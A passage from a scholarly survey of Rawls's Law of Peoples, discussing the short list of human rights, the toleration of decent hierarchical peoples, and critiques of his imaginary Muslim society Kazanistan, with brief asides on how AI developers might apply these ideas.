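Rawls's short list disappointed many defenders of human rights. Tasioulas (2002), in *From Utopia to Kazanistan*, criticized his "human rights minimalism" and rejected the idea that we can hope for nothing better than a society like Kazanistan, which he considered a counsel of despair. Buchanan (2010), in *The Egalitarianism of Human Rights*, called Rawls's discussion "deeply revisionist and controversial though fragmentary".

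In an earlier book, which Cuffaro quotes, Buchanan described a society that seems to violate none of the rights on Rawls's list. A hereditary caste lives permanently in poverty, barely above subsistence. Women receive no education, take no part in politics and may leave the home only under tight restrictions. Cuffaro replies that confining women to the home violates Article 13, on freedom of movement, and that such a society would probably violate Article 16 as well. Freedom of thought under Article 18 also seems to presuppose some education. As for the caste, Rawls's idea of subsistence includes general economic means, not only enough food to survive.

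Under the short list, only the point about the caste holds, and even there a family could have minimum economic security and remain poor for generations. The other replies depend on the long reading. So Cuffaro's defense succeeds only if Rawls meant the footnote more or less literally, which is what is in doubt.

Rawls's consultation requirement also answers Buchanan, without depending on the footnote. The society Buchanan describes may not violate any urgent human right by excluding women from politics, since even the longer list omits Article 21. But it would not be decent if women had no body to represent them, because the consultation hierarchy must include every group. Borrowing Rawls's whole test therefore gives more protection against such cases than borrowing only his list of rights.

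Critics also ask why the list should stop where it does. Rawls's most direct answer is that any system of social cooperation needs these rights, and that a government that regularly violates them is only commanding people by force. Freeman considers this the central idea. People can still cooperate with others and pursue a good of their own without the vote, but not if the state enslaves, starves or tortures them.

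Buchanan objects that a very unequal society can hold together without much force, as in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, and that a society may give everyone's good some weight but give some people's very little. Freeman answers that cooperation in Rawls's sense is more than orderly behavior because it involves fair terms and concern for each participant's good, which rules out Huxley's world. Katzer points out that even if Freeman is right, the argument explains why the rights needed for cooperation belong on the list, but not why others should be left off.

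Rawls also wanted to avoid a list of human rights that other peoples could dismiss as parochial, or peculiar to the West. Katzer replies that a right is not parochial just because only some traditions have accepted it so far, since Rawls imposes his own short list on societies that have never accepted it. It would be parochial to assume without examination that liberal rights suit everyone. Whether a longer list is parochial therefore depends on the reasons for it.

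Katzer finds a better argument for a short list of human rights in Rawls's remarks on self-determination. It is good for people to take part in a political culture they are attached to, even if it is not liberal, and a longer list of rights would require them to give up more of that culture. Liberals therefore have to weigh their commitment to equal citizenship against a people's interest in governing itself. If a society fails to secure even the rights on the short list, its political system no longer protects the good of all its members, and its self-determination no longer warrants respect.

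Self-determination does not clearly justify Rawls's short list of rights. It is a strong reason against imposing liberal rights by invasion or sanctions, but a weaker one against milder methods, such as offering incentives for reform. Governments usually use these milder methods to promote the rights that Rawls leaves out. A developer that declines to build a local norm into its product arguably puts even less pressure on a country, so the case for a short list may be weaker when applied to AI.

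The philosopher David Reidy, whom Katzer discusses, tries to reduce the conflict between Rawls and existing human rights law. In his reading, Rawls's rights bind every state whether or not it has consented, while most rights in international treaties bind only the states that have joined, so liberals could support both Rawls's list and the treaties. Katzer answers that governments also informally press states to join the treaties, for example by considering human rights when they distribute development aid. Reidy's distinction is still useful for a developer, who could use Rawls's short list for all countries and also take account of what a particular government has promised. Most states, for example, have ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights of 1966, which covers free expression, voting and discrimination.

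### The list as an overlapping consensus

Herr (2022), in *Overlapping consensus view of human rights*, defends the short list as the basis for lasting agreement. Herr extends Rawls's idea of an overlapping consensus from citizens to peoples. Each people should be able to fit the urgent human rights into its own religion or philosophy as a "module", a part that many different doctrines can support. A people that accepted a longer list only because of outside pressure would stop supporting it once the pressure ended.

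Decent peoples honor these rights by definition, so Herr needs to show that an actual doctrine can support them, and chooses Islam as the example. In the Qur'an, human beings are God's deputies on earth, and many scholars infer from this that God commands people to protect human dignity. The legal scholar Khaled Abou El Fadl finds a basis for individual rights in the work of premodern jurists, who protected the "necessities" of religion, life, intellect, lineage or honor, and property. A verse against compulsion in religion supports freedom for non-Muslims.

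Herr argues that, with suitable reinterpretation, the rights are a workable approximation to Islamic values. Herr does not claim that they follow deductively from Islamic texts, and concedes that Islamic law has historically condoned violations of them. Rawls had described a similar relation between utilitarianism and his principles of justice. Utilitarians want to maximize happiness, but they know too little to calculate every consequence, so they could accept the principles as a good enough approximation.

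Peter Jones argues that any list of rights that all doctrines agree on would be too meager to be worth having. Herr replies that only liberal and decent peoples need to agree. David Miller points out that the list would omit rights that depend on the value of individual autonomy. Herr accepts this but does not see it as a weakness, since many Muslims would refuse a list that they could not affirm on religious grounds.

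Herr makes a good case that the short list is not distinctively Western, but a weaker one that it should be short. Abou El Fadl also derives a right to rational development, which includes freedom of expression and assembly, from the value of the human intellect. Those freedoms are in neither the short list nor Articles 3 to 18. If Islam can be reinterpreted to include them, a consensus might support more rights than Rawls included.

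Cohen, in *Minimalism About Human Rights*, distinguishes two kinds of minimalism. One keeps the shared justification of rights thin, so that each doctrine can supply its own reasons, and the other keeps the list of rights short. Cohen supports the thin justification but faults Rawls for the short list. Herr answers that Rawls's list is the minimum on which all well-functioning societies ought to agree. Abou El Fadl's work gives some reason to side with Cohen, because it suggests that a thin shared justification need not lead to a short list.

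### Whether only democracies can protect these rights

A government without elections may be unable to secure even the short list of rights. If a police chief in a democracy jails farmers without trial, their relatives can go to the newspapers and vote against the government that appointed him. In a consultation hierarchy, the body that represents the farmers can object and demand a reply, but it cannot remove the rulers if they protect the chief.

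Some argue that people need full democratic and liberal rights to prevent violations of human rights, and Rawls conceded that "indeed it may be true". But his own claim was conceptual. He held that we can imagine a decent hierarchical society and ask whether we should tolerate it if it existed. He also accepted that the case for liberal democracy would be made if history and political thought showed hierarchical regimes to be always, or nearly always, oppressive.

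Cuffaro concludes that a right to democracy could join the list if experience showed that the other rights depended on it. Adding it would leave no decent hierarchical peoples to tolerate, so whether the category has any members depends partly on evidence that Rawls did not try to assess. A developer would need to know what happens in a country's courts, police stations and prisons, not just what its constitution says.

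## The argument for tolerating decent peoples and the charge of inconsistency

If a decent people existed, liberal peoples would owe it toleration, which includes cooperating with it as an equal. In return, it would take on the obligations of a member of the Society of Peoples, including a "duty of civility" to explain its conduct toward other peoples with reasons they can share.

### Rawls's argument

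Rawls makes the case in several parts of his book. Put in order, it has five steps:

1. Liberal peoples may not assume at the outset that every non-liberal society deserves sanctions. They must first work out which principles should govern relations between peoples.
2. Decent peoples would choose the same eight principles that liberal peoples choose.
3. Denying respect to a people requires strong reasons. The obvious ones, that it violates human rights or gives its members no say, do not apply to a decent people.
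4. Decent peoples can reform themselves, and respect encourages reform where contempt might stifle it.
5. Mutual respect among peoples, and the reforms it encourages, outweigh the lack of liberal justice inside decent societies. Liberal peoples should therefore accept decent peoples as equals.

In the first step of his argument, Rawls agrees with his opponent that non-liberal societies fail to treat persons as free and equal, but denies that they are *therefore* always open to some political, economic or military sanction. He italicizes "therefore" because that conclusion also depends on what one people may do to another, which the opponent has not considered. Similarly, someone may correctly judge that a neighbor runs a household unfairly and still have no right to punish the neighbor.

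For the same reason, Rawls rejects the single worldwide original position proposed by some cosmopolitans, philosophers who hold that justice is ultimately owed to individuals wherever they live. Its parties would represent persons instead of peoples and would choose equal liberal rights for everyone. Liberal foreign policy would then aim to make every society liberal. Rawls objects that this procedure assumes from the start that only liberal societies are acceptable.

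### The original position for decent peoples

To support the second step, Rawls imagines representatives of decent hierarchical peoples behind their own veil of ignorance. Decent peoples do not fight aggressive wars, so their representatives accept equal standing among peoples as fair. Each people has a common good idea of justice, so its representatives try to protect the human rights and good of its members, and the people's security and independence. They also value trade and accept that peoples should help one another when in need. Rawls concludes that they would adopt the eight principles, which follows almost directly from his definition of a decent people.

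Rawls never uses an original position to work out how a decent people should organize itself at home, because the parties to an original position must be equals and a decent hierarchical people does not regard its members as equal citizens. Rawls himself raises the objection that it seems inconsistent, or unfair, to treat peoples as equals when some of them do not treat their own members equally.

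Rawls answers with two comparisons. A government may consult the Catholic and Congregational churches as equals on policy, although only the Catholic Church is a hierarchy. Universities also choose their presidents in different ways. One may consult recognized groups, another may hold an election in which even undergraduates vote, and a third may give some voters more votes than others. It can still be right to treat these universities as equals for certain purposes.

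The comparisons show that equality between organizations does not require equality within them. But a Catholic who has no say in choosing a bishop can still vote and go to court, because the state guarantees both rights. A member of a decent people who has no say in choosing its rulers has no larger body to turn to.

### The injustice that Rawls accepts

The last three steps concern respect. Rawls thinks that peoples take a proper pride in their histories and achievements, and that denying a people respect can wound both the people and its members and leave them bitter and resentful. This harm and the good of taking part in one's own political culture together give a reason to let a people determine its own affairs. A decent people's officials must answer dissenters on the merits and may not dismiss them as incompetent.

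Rawls suggests that such dissent can change a people's idea of justice over time. He believes liberal democracy is superior to other forms of society and argues that liberals who share this belief should have confidence in it. He thinks a decent people that receives due respect may be more likely to see the advantages of liberal institutions and adopt them on its own. Rawls gives no evidence for this prediction.

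Rawls concedes that the world he describes is not fully just by liberal principles, and that permitting this injustice requires strong reasons. The most important reason he offers is mutual respect among peoples. He acknowledges that liberals who impose sanctions may be mistaken or arrogant, but his case also rests on his view that some features of a decent people's institutions deserve respect. He also points out that liberal societies tolerate one another even though some are far more egalitarian than others.

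### What toleration forbids and permits

Rawls rules out rewards as well as punishments.

| Action toward a decent people | Rawls's view |
|---|---|
| Military, economic or diplomatic sanctions to make it change its ways | Forbidden |
| Refusal to recognize it as an equal member of the Society of Peoples | Forbidden |
| Incentives from a body like the United Nations to become more liberal | Forbidden, because they would cause serious conflict among the members |
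| Subsidies from a liberal government for the same purpose | Forbidden, though private citizens may raise funds |
| A loan for liberal reforms that the decent people itself requests | Permitted, on the same basis as other loans |
| Criticism of its institutions | Permitted |

Rawls rejects subsidies because self-determination is an important good for a people, and liberal foreign policy should avoid even the appearance of coercion.

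Rawls's readers disagree about how much criticism of decent peoples he allows. In *What Self-Governing Peoples Owe to One Another*, Macedo (2004) reads him as barring even official criticism by liberal governments. But the passage Macedo quotes concerns subsidies, and elsewhere Rawls calls raising objections "the right of liberal peoples", who may base them on political liberalism, religion or philosophy. A liberal government can apparently tell a decent people that its treatment of women is unjust, but it may not use that judgment to justify intervention, because a case for intervention has to rest on reasons that all members of the Society of Peoples share.

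### The charge of inconsistency

Liberals tolerate many illiberal beliefs in their own societies. A church may teach that wives should obey their husbands and may ordain only men. But it may not write this teaching into law, take away women's votes or reserve public office for its own members, and Rawls holds that a doctrine that cannot support a democratic society is unreasonable. Yet he also holds that a decent people's government may reserve high office for one faith and need not give each member an equal vote. He therefore extends toleration to foreign governments that, to some degree, use the state to impose a doctrine, even though toleration at home protects individuals from this.

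Kok-Chor Tan has pressed this charge repeatedly. In *Critical Notice*, a review of Rawls's book, Tan (2001) argued that liberals can tolerate non-liberal religions and philosophies but cannot tolerate alternatives to liberal politics without inconsistency. Tan cited the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who held that anyone advancing a political theory must claim that it is true and therefore treat theories that contradict it as false.

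Dworkin's point does little to weaken Rawls's position, because a liberal can believe that hierarchical government is unjust, as Rawls does, and still ask how to treat a people that lives under it. The objection based on the distinction between political and non-political views is harder to answer. Tan (2005), in *International Toleration*, supports it with a passage from *Political Liberalism*, Rawls's 1993 book on justice within one society. Rawls wrote that if believers insist that a people's salvation justifies civil strife, liberals may have no choice but to deny this, even though they usually avoid taking sides on religion. Within a liberal society, then, Rawls defends the liberal constitution against its rivals.

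This objection is to the third step of Rawls's argument, where he says there are no strong reasons for denying respect to a decent people. Tan offers the reason that such a people's government denies equal citizenship.

The philosopher Thomas Porter gives the most direct reply to the charge, in an argument that Pietro Maffettone summarizes in *Toleration, Decency and Self-Determination in The Law of Peoples*. Porter argues that the same principle applies at home and abroad, namely that liberals owe a justification to non-liberals who are willing, for the right reasons, to comply with a liberal conception of justice. A devout citizen may reject liberal philosophy yet honor the constitution out of fairness to fellow citizens, just as a decent people rejects a liberal constitution but honors the Law of Peoples out of fairness to other peoples.

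Porter's reply shows that Rawls applies one principle consistently, but not that the principle should carry as much weight abroad as at home. The devout citizen's beliefs bind nobody else, whereas a people's institutions bind all its members, including those who object. Maffettone acknowledges that the liberal commitment to justifying rules to those who must follow them conflicts here with the commitment to liberal justice for individuals, and does not try to settle which should prevail. The third step is therefore consistent, but defending it still requires a reason to put fairness between peoples ahead of fairness within them.

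### Why liberal peoples would not choose stronger principles

Another objection to the second step concerns how the eight principles are chosen. Liberal peoples choose them first, with no decent peoples present. The philosopher Thomas Pogge finds it unclear why liberal peoples' representatives would settle for Rawls's short list of human rights when they could add free speech, equal liberty of conscience and democratic participation. If they did, decent peoples could not accept the principles, and the argument for tolerating them would fail.

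Rawls argues that liberal peoples cannot know in advance that non-liberal societies deserve sanctions. Tan replies that they cannot know in advance that such societies deserve toleration either. In effect, each accuses the other of assuming his conclusion. Tan's objection is that we are supposed to use a theory of justice to decide what to tolerate, so we should not choose its principles in order to include decent peoples. The political theorist Charles Beitz makes a similar complaint.

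Samuel Freeman offers a reply that does not assume toleration. He argues that the representatives of liberal peoples care only about justice in their own societies. They want every other people to be at least decent, because governments that violate human rights tend to endanger peace, but they gain nothing for their own citizens by requiring every people to be liberal.

Maffettone adds that stronger principles would be redundant, because liberal peoples already guarantee liberal rights at home. If they also wrote those rights into the Law of Peoples, each would lose some control over how to interpret them. Suppose a liberal country suffers repeated terrorist attacks and its parliament wants to restrict speech that indirectly supports the terrorists. The restriction would concern the whole Society of Peoples, so the country's voters could no longer settle it alone. Maffettone considers the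 reply that international guarantees would make the rights more secure, but rejects it because Rawls assumes at this stage that liberal peoples already honor their own principles.

These replies successfully defend the second step against the charge that Rawls designed the principles to suit decent peoples, but they do not show that liberal peoples would always put self-determination first. Tan notes that the European Union requires liberal democratic reform for membership, so some real liberal peoples have given up some control in return for common standards.

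Tan also replies to Freeman that the parties should represent individuals rather than peoples. Someone who did not know which country they would live in would want liberal rights everywhere, including the freedom to form and revise their own idea of a good life. Maffettone responds that individuals may also have an interest in the self-determination of their political community. Rawls's domestic theory of justice leaves this interest out because it assumes a society without neighbors, where nobody needs to worry about outside control. If individuals do have this interest, a people's right to govern itself could rest entirely on what that right does for its members.

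Maffettone presents this as a conjecture and leaves open how much weight the interest has. The weight probably differs from person to person. A member of the established religion whose group usually gets its way has more to gain from self-determination than a member of a minority that the rulers consult but regularly overrule.

### Leaving a church and leaving a country

Tan's next objection weakens the comparison with churches. A liberal state can tolerate an illiberal church partly because the church's members can leave and keep the same rights and protection as citizens.

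Leaving a country is far harder. In *Political Liberalism*, Rawls calls it a grave step because it means leaving the society whose language we use to understand ourselves and our aims. He requires decent peoples to permit emigration but does not require any other people to admit those who leave, and he grants peoples at least a qualified right to limit immigration.

Tan points out that refugee law would not fill this gap. The 1951 Refugee Convention protects people with a well-founded fear of persecution on grounds such as religion or political opinion. A decent people persecutes nobody, so its discontented members would not qualify. If a liberal country accepted them anyway, it would imply that their society had treated them unjustly, which is hard to reconcile with counting that society as a member in good standing.

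None of Rawls's defenders discussed here fully answers this objection. The comparison with churches still shows that internally unequal organizations can deal with one another as equals, but it cannot show that toleration burdens individuals as little abroad as at home. Rawls could narrow this difference by requiring liberal peoples to admit people who want to leave decent societies. Liberal peoples would then bear part of the burden of their toleration, but they would lose some control over immigration.

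### Whether a decent people must oppress its members

The philosopher Blain Neufeld, whose objection Maffettone examines, doubts that the idea of a decent people is coherent. Neufeld holds that political liberalism rests on civic respect, roughly the respect that citizens owe one another as citizens. He uses Rawls's own claim that a democratic state can keep everyone loyal to one comprehensive doctrine only by using its power oppressively. Decent peoples also contain religious minorities and dissenters, yet their idea of justice rests on a comprehensive doctrine. It seems to follow from Rawls's reasoning that they could stay united only through oppression. If so, liberals would have a strong reason to deny them respect, and the third step would fail.

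Maffettone replies that restricting differences is not always oppressive. A state that requires children of every sect to attend school limits how their parents may live, but few people would call this oppression. To call a use of power oppressive, we need a standard of legitimate power, and *Political Liberalism* uses basic liberal rights as that standard. Applying this standard to a decent people assumes that every society must be liberal, which is the point in dispute.

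Maffettone also argues that the deep pluralism Rawls describes arises under free institutions. Where institutions are decent but not free, people may be less deeply divided, and sustaining a shared doctrine may require less force.

The point about standards answers the charge of incoherence, because a decent people can restrict differences without oppression in Rawls's sense if it honors the urgent human rights and takes consultation seriously. The point about pluralism is less reassuring. People may disagree less because the government licenses newspapers and favors one religion, and if so, the restrictions have partly produced the agreement that is supposed to excuse them. Tan suspects that a hierarchical society with no visible dissent may be a successful tyranny.

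### Equal worth and the reasons governments may give

Williams (2017), in *War and Global Public Reason*, argues that Rawls's toleration also restricts how governments may debate their common affairs. They may use only reasons that liberal and decent peoples share. Decent peoples need not believe that all persons have equal worth, so a liberal government may not rely on equal worth when it argues for a particular interpretation of the eight principles.

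According to Williams, a people could be decent in Rawls's sense and still punish the murder of some members more severely than the murder of others, as long as it adequately protected everyone's human rights. Williams thinks Rawls's requirement that officials treat similar cases similarly would not prevent this, because each society must be left to decide which cases are similar. The example depends on the short list of human rights. If Articles 3 to 18 of the Universal Declaration also count, Article 7's guarantee of equal protection seems to rule it out.

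Williams's main concern is war. Governments must judge whether an attack's expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the good it would do. Suppose two allies can halt an invasion by bombing a railway yard, but the bombs will kill about fifty villagers. One ally counts every villager's life equally, while the other believes that lives in the villagers' caste matter less. Both honor human rights and accept this limit on conduct in war, but they cannot agree on how to apply it. The first ally is also not allowed to argue that the second is mistaken about the villagers' worth.

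This objection also applies to the second step. Even if decent peoples choose the same eight principles, they may not agree enough to settle the questions those principles raise. Rawls's defenders could answer that peoples might adopt a rule that counts all civilians alike without agreeing on the reason for it. A representative who does not know which people they represent has good reason to want other peoples to count that people's civilians fully. But this does not explain why a people that ranks its own members would want the lower-ranked to count as much as the rest. The reply preserves the agreement on principles only if decent peoples accept more equality in war than they practice at home.

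The restriction applies to the reasons governments give one another, not to what citizens may say. A developer who applied it to a model that talks with individuals would extend it far beyond the setting Rawls had in mind.

### Self-government as a reason for respect

Macedo supplies the reason that Porter's reply lacks. He considers it a poor defense of Rawls to say, as many readers assume, that Rawls demands less abroad because the world is more diverse than any single society. That defense would let disagreement alone decide what justice requires. It also suits authoritarian rulers, who can claim to speak for their people's culture. Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's longtime leader, argued that Asian societies put family and community ahead of free expression. The political scientist Jack Donnelly answered that if this is true, Asians can be trusted to exercise the usual rights in ways that fit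 their values.

Macedo bases respect on collective self-government instead. The members of a people make binding laws for a territory, tax one another, punish crimes and may send their young adults to war. They take a responsibility for one another that they do not take for outsiders. Americans, in Macedo's example, accept responsibility for what happens in Mississippi but not in Chihuahua, across the border in Mexico. If a self-governing people makes a mistake about justice, the mistake is "theirs to make".

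The philosopher Martha Nussbaum asked why a group should receive more deference once it forms a state. Macedo answers that a state does things for its members that no church or club does. This also helps answer the charge of inconsistency. A church that tries to write its doctrine into law at home is seeking power over fellow citizens, who are entitled to an equal share in governing. A decent people that adopts an official religion does not govern liberals abroad, and its own members have a procedure for deciding what to do.

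But the powers on Macedo's list are also powers over people who disagree. The more a state can take from its members, the more it matters whether they have a real share in controlling it. Macedo says respect is due only if all the members rule themselves together, which is more than Rawls requires. Rawls's guidelines allow rulers to decide against the same group every time they consult it. The resulting mistakes then belong to that group's members only in a weak sense.

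Tan imagines a society where women can challenge their subordinate position only through male heads of household or religious leaders. Such a society would fail Rawls's test, because he requires some of the women's representatives to be women. Tan's broader point still holds, though, because dissenters must work through the hierarchy they are challenging. Macedo's argument therefore supports the third step best for societies where consultation gives every group real influence, and supports it less as that influence shrinks.

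Macedo also gives practical reasons for restraint. Outsiders often misunderstand the societies they are trying to help. In Bangladesh, for example, aid agencies promoted wells whose water turned out to contain arsenic. People in many former colonies deeply resent Western interference. Women in traditional societies may prefer gradual change to a break with a way of life they value. These reasons favor caution toward many societies, including some that are not decent, so they cannot explain why decent peoples in particular deserve equal standing.

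### Whether respect rules out all pressure

Tan's remaining objection is to the final step, where Rawls weighs liberal justice against mutual respect. Tan thinks liberals can pursue both if they separate judging a society from intervening in it. Judging that a people falls short of justice is not enough to permit an invasion, which would also have to be a last resort, proportionate and likely to succeed. Liberal peoples could deny decent peoples full standing and promote reform by peaceful means, such as public debate, educational exchanges, trade incentives and conditions for joining a trading bloc.

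On this view, liberal peoples would often have to accommodate decent peoples because the world is imperfect, but their long-term aim would still be a world of liberal societies. For Rawls, by contrast, decent peoples have a place even in the ideal Society of Peoples.

Tan sometimes overstates the difference by claiming that Rawls leaves no moral basis for criticizing decent peoples. Rawls acknowledges that they do not treat their members justly as free and equal citizens, and he permits objections on that ground. He and Tan disagree instead about whether liberal governments may deny decent peoples equal membership or offer them incentives to change.

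Jenkins (2005), in *Being Liberal Abroad*, defends Rawls by asking how liberals may rightly bring about the world they want. Liberals believe that political power should follow principles that the people living under it can endorse. A government that uses its power to push a decent people toward liberalism may go against that belief, even if the reforms are good and a world of liberal democracies would be best. Jenkins reads Rawls as respecting a decent people because its individual members largely endorse their political life, and so she denies that he values peoples above persons.

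This defense weakens when members do not endorse their society's idea of justice. Jenkins acknowledges that those who reject it altogether can only emigrate. She also questions Rawls's decision to group all forms of pressure together and forbid them "in one clean sweep". His argument gives good grounds for ruling out a tariff, which can leave a poor country with little choice, but much weaker grounds for ruling out an offer to pay for a general election, which the country's government can turn down.

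## Kazanistan and its critics

Kazanistan, an imaginary Muslim country, is Rawls's only example of a decent people and takes up about three pages of *The Law of Peoples*. His critics object to his description of it, his sources, and his remark that we can hope for nothing better.

### The country Rawls imagined

Kazanistan does not separate religion from the state. Islam is the favored religion, and only Muslims can hold the upper political and judicial offices and influence the main decisions, including foreign policy. People of other faiths worship without fear and keep their other civic rights. The government encourages them to develop their own culture and to take part in public life.

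The minorities have lived there for generations, some because of conquests long ago and others because the country let their ancestors immigrate. Muslims do not treat them as inferiors. The rulers believe that people naturally want to be loyal to the country they were born in, and will be unless it treats them unfairly. To strengthen that loyalty, the rulers admit non-Muslims to the army, including its higher ranks. A Christian in Kazanistan could command a division but could not sit on the highest court. According to Rawls, the policy has worked, and the minorities have supported the government in times of danger.

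Rawls gives Kazanistan's rulers a religious doctrine to explain their tolerance. It holds that God wills the differences between religions, that only God may punish wrong belief, that communities of different beliefs should respect one another, and that belief in natural religion is inborn in everyone. He took these principles from an essay by Roy Mottahedeh, a historian of Islam at Harvard.

Rawls writes that, "unlike most Muslim rulers", those of Kazanistan have not sought empire and territory, partly because its theologians understand jihad as a spiritual and moral duty and not as war. This is hard to reconcile with the old conquests that produced some of its minorities. Perhaps he meant that earlier rulers, or another people, made these conquests, but he does not explain.

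The bodies that represent Kazanistan's groups meet in assemblies, where they can object to government policies and the government must reply. Rawls imagines that such dissent has led to important reforms in the rights and role of women. He does not describe the old norms or the new rights.

### What the example is meant to prove

Rawls uses Kazanistan to show that we can coherently describe a decent hierarchical people, one that combines an official religion and unequal access to office with secure human rights and real consultation. He also suggests that such a government is viable, provided that its rulers do not favor the rich or come to enjoy power for its own sake. This is a large condition, because he describes no institution that could remove rulers who do either.

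Rawls did not claim that Kazanistan is perfectly just, or that any such country exists. He wrote that his theory does not presuppose real decent peoples any more than it presupposes real and reasonably just democracies, and that neither exists if we set the standard very high.

In two places, however, Rawls went beyond coherence and made claims that need more support than an imaginary example can give. He wrote that a society like Kazanistan might well exist, since it is "not without precedent in the real world". For this he refers to a note, citing the historian Bernard Lewis, on the spiritual reading of jihad, which he says was once common in Islamic countries. He mentions in the preceding note that the Ottoman Empire tolerated Jews and Christians and invited them to its capital. These are precedents for two features of Kazanistan, but not for a consultation hierarchy or for a society that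 combines all the features. He also wrote that something like Kazanistan is "the best we can realistically—and coherently—hope for".

### How Rawls came to invent it

*Islam, Rawls, and the Disciplinary Limits of Late Twentieth-Century Liberal Philosophy* (Idris, 2020) traces Kazanistan through the drafts, notes and letters in Rawls's papers at Harvard. The drafts begin in 1992, but Kazanistan appears only in the final revisions of March 1998. On March 3 Charles Beitz sent Rawls comments on two sections of the manuscript. Two days later Rawls told another colleague he was worried that the last thing he wrote "may strike people as loony". He wrote to Beitz about Kazanistan on March 8 and to Mottahedeh on March 9.

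By then the category that Kazanistan illustrates was at least five years old. Rawls's 1993 essay already described hierarchical societies and a consultation hierarchy, which he based on Hegel. So he did not get the idea of a decent people from studying Muslim societies, but had it before he looked for a people to fit it.

Rawls's interest in Islam grew slowly and partly by chance. A memo he wrote for a New York seminar in November 1993 touched on the position of women in Muslim countries. In September 1994 the German philosopher Wilfried Hinsch sent him material on Islam and democracy, including two articles from a German newspaper, and pointed out that *shura*, the Islamic idea of consultation, resembled Rawls's consultation hierarchy. Rawls also kept an essay by Mottahedeh on consultation in the Middle East of the ninth to eleventh centuries, which may have informed his footnote about consultation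 under the caliphs.

Rawls's folder on Islam held a modest number of articles, and on the pages about Kazanistan he cites only Mottahedeh and Lewis on Islamic subjects. He was selective even with Mottahedeh, who published a reply in 1995 to Samuel Huntington's theory of a "clash of civilizations". Mottahedeh objected that Muslims differ greatly from one another, and that Huntington assumed religion determines how Muslims behave but not how Christians do. Idris found no copy of this reply in the archive and thinks it would at least have complicated Rawls's account of Kazanistan.

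None of this refutes the example, since a philosopher can invent a coherent society quickly. But the drafting history does weaken the claim about precedent, which depends on how much history Rawls knew.

### Whether the example stereotypes Muslims

In a companion article, *The Kazanistan Papers* (2020), Idris contrasts Rawls's philosophical treatment of Islam with the world politics recorded in the same archive. Rahmouni (2025) develops the contrast in an Arabic study that borrows Idris's title and much of his evidence. Rahmouni, of the University of Tunis El Manar, reports that Rawls kept press articles about the rape of Muslim women in Bosnia and about the jihad in Afghanistan. Rawls was also invited to lecture in Tel Aviv on what his philosophy could contribute to peace in the Middle East, and feared he knew too little about the region to help. Unlike these places, Kazanistan has no foreign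 occupier, no named neighbors, and almost no history. Rahmouni concludes that Rawls invented a Muslim people when he could have learned about a real one.

Rahmouni mainly objects to the features of Kazanistan that Rawls chose to emphasize: it consults its people, improves the position of women and has given up holy war. Rahmouni thinks these features address the worries an American liberal of the 1990s would have had about a Muslim country. Rawls plainly rejected the hostile view that Islam is inherently violent and oppressive. But in Rahmouni's view he answered it on its own terms, by imagining "good" Muslims who had reformed, and so turned Islam into an exercise in liberal values. Mottahedeh, by contrast, looked for tolerance within Islamic history.

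The phrase "unlike most Muslim rulers" supports Rahmouni, because it implies that expansion is normal for Muslims and that peace needs explaining. But Rawls's standard example of an aggressive society is Christian Europe during the wars of religion. Rahmouni's argument from the country's name is weaker. Rahmouni connects the name with the contempt that the ending "-stan" (Persian for "land") can carry in English, but Rawls never explained the name, and several of Rahmouni's illustrations, such as the 2006 film *Borat*, are later than Rawls's book. Antoine Hatzenberger has suggested a more innocent origin in Kazan, the capital of Tatarstan in Russia.

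Not all scholars who write from or about Muslim societies find Kazanistan insulting. In *Justice as the Foundation of Global Peace*, published in *Spektrum Iran*, Houshmand (2024) treats it as a serious model of a decent Muslim society and a partner in keeping the peace. He stresses that a decent people need not be religious, and he warns against calling such societies "traditional" as opposed to "modern", since they change and can reform themselves in their own way. He reads the example as allowing a Muslim people to be an equal member of the Society of Peoples without first becoming liberal.

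If the charge of stereotyping is right, nobody should use Kazanistan as a guide to what Muslims believe or what their societies need. The argument for toleration would still hold, because it does not depend on Islam. Rawls could have described a Catholic or Buddhist people with the same institutions and drawn the same conclusion.

### Whether such a society could last

El Amine (2021), in *Political Liberalism, Western History, and the Conjectural Non-West*, makes a more damaging argument, this one about Rawls's method. Political liberalism is supposed to avoid controversial theories of human nature, so it starts from the institutions of modern societies and the conditions they create, above all the need for people of different religions to live together in one state. Rawls uses these conditions to explain how liberal democracy arose in the West. He treats the Reformation as important mainly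 because it divided Christians and so created lasting pluralism, though El Amine thinks he sometimes slips into crediting Protestant ideas.

Rawls stops reasoning from institutions when he turns to Kazanistan, and reasons from beliefs instead. He attributes the country's peacefulness to its theologians' interpretation of jihad, and its tolerance to its rulers' beliefs about God. Yet he also assumes that it has a diverse population, a state, and a place in the international system of states. According to El Amine, he uses these same features to explain why Western societies became liberal. If they had that effect in Europe, they should have it in Kazanistan too. She concludes that "if political liberalism is institutional, then decent societies are impossible".

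Rawls's defenders may reply that Kazanistan is only hypothetical. El Amine invokes an Arabic proverb to say that this excuse is uglier than the mistake. A hypothetical in political liberalism is supposed to idealize existing institutions, as Rawls's well-ordered democracy idealizes real democracies. Kazanistan idealizes no existing Muslim country, and Rawls assembled it from ideas that belong to an earlier period.

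El Amine's claim that Kazanistan is impossible is probably too strong. The argument works only if diversity and statehood produce liberalism everywhere, and Rawls could reply that they did so in Europe only alongside other causes, or only after a very long time. The Ottoman Empire contained many faiths for centuries without becoming a liberal democracy. El Amine could answer that an old empire is not a modern state. That is true, but it also means that the Ottoman Empire is not a precedent for Kazanistan.

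A weaker version of her conclusion is easier to defend. Kazanistan may be possible but unstable, because its people can question its inequalities and its officials must answer. Its judges have already agreed that some norms about women conflict with the common good. The Christian general might ask them why he may defend the country but not help to govern it. The judges could say that Kazanistan's priorities include being a Muslim people, but they would have to repeat that answer whenever a later general asked.

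Rawls hoped that decent peoples would become more liberal on their own, so he would not have minded if they eventually gave in. Houshmand makes a similar point with the example of eighteenth-century Britain, which had constitutional government, some human rights and limited representation, and gradually became a democracy. Britain at that time also traded in slaves and fought wars for territory, so it would have failed Rawls's test. The example still suggests that partly representative government can last for generations and yet be a transitional stage.

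If El Amine's strong claim is right, liberals have nobody to tolerate under this part of the theory. If decent societies are merely unstable, liberals still owe them toleration for as long as they last. But Rawls includes decent peoples even in his ideal world, which would be harder to justify if the best of them tend to turn liberal. Instability would also mean that judgments about whether a country is decent, or about what its people accept, go out of date.

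### Whether it asks too little

Tasioulas had good reason to reject the remark that Kazanistan is the best we can hope for, since Rawls himself thought liberal democracy superior.

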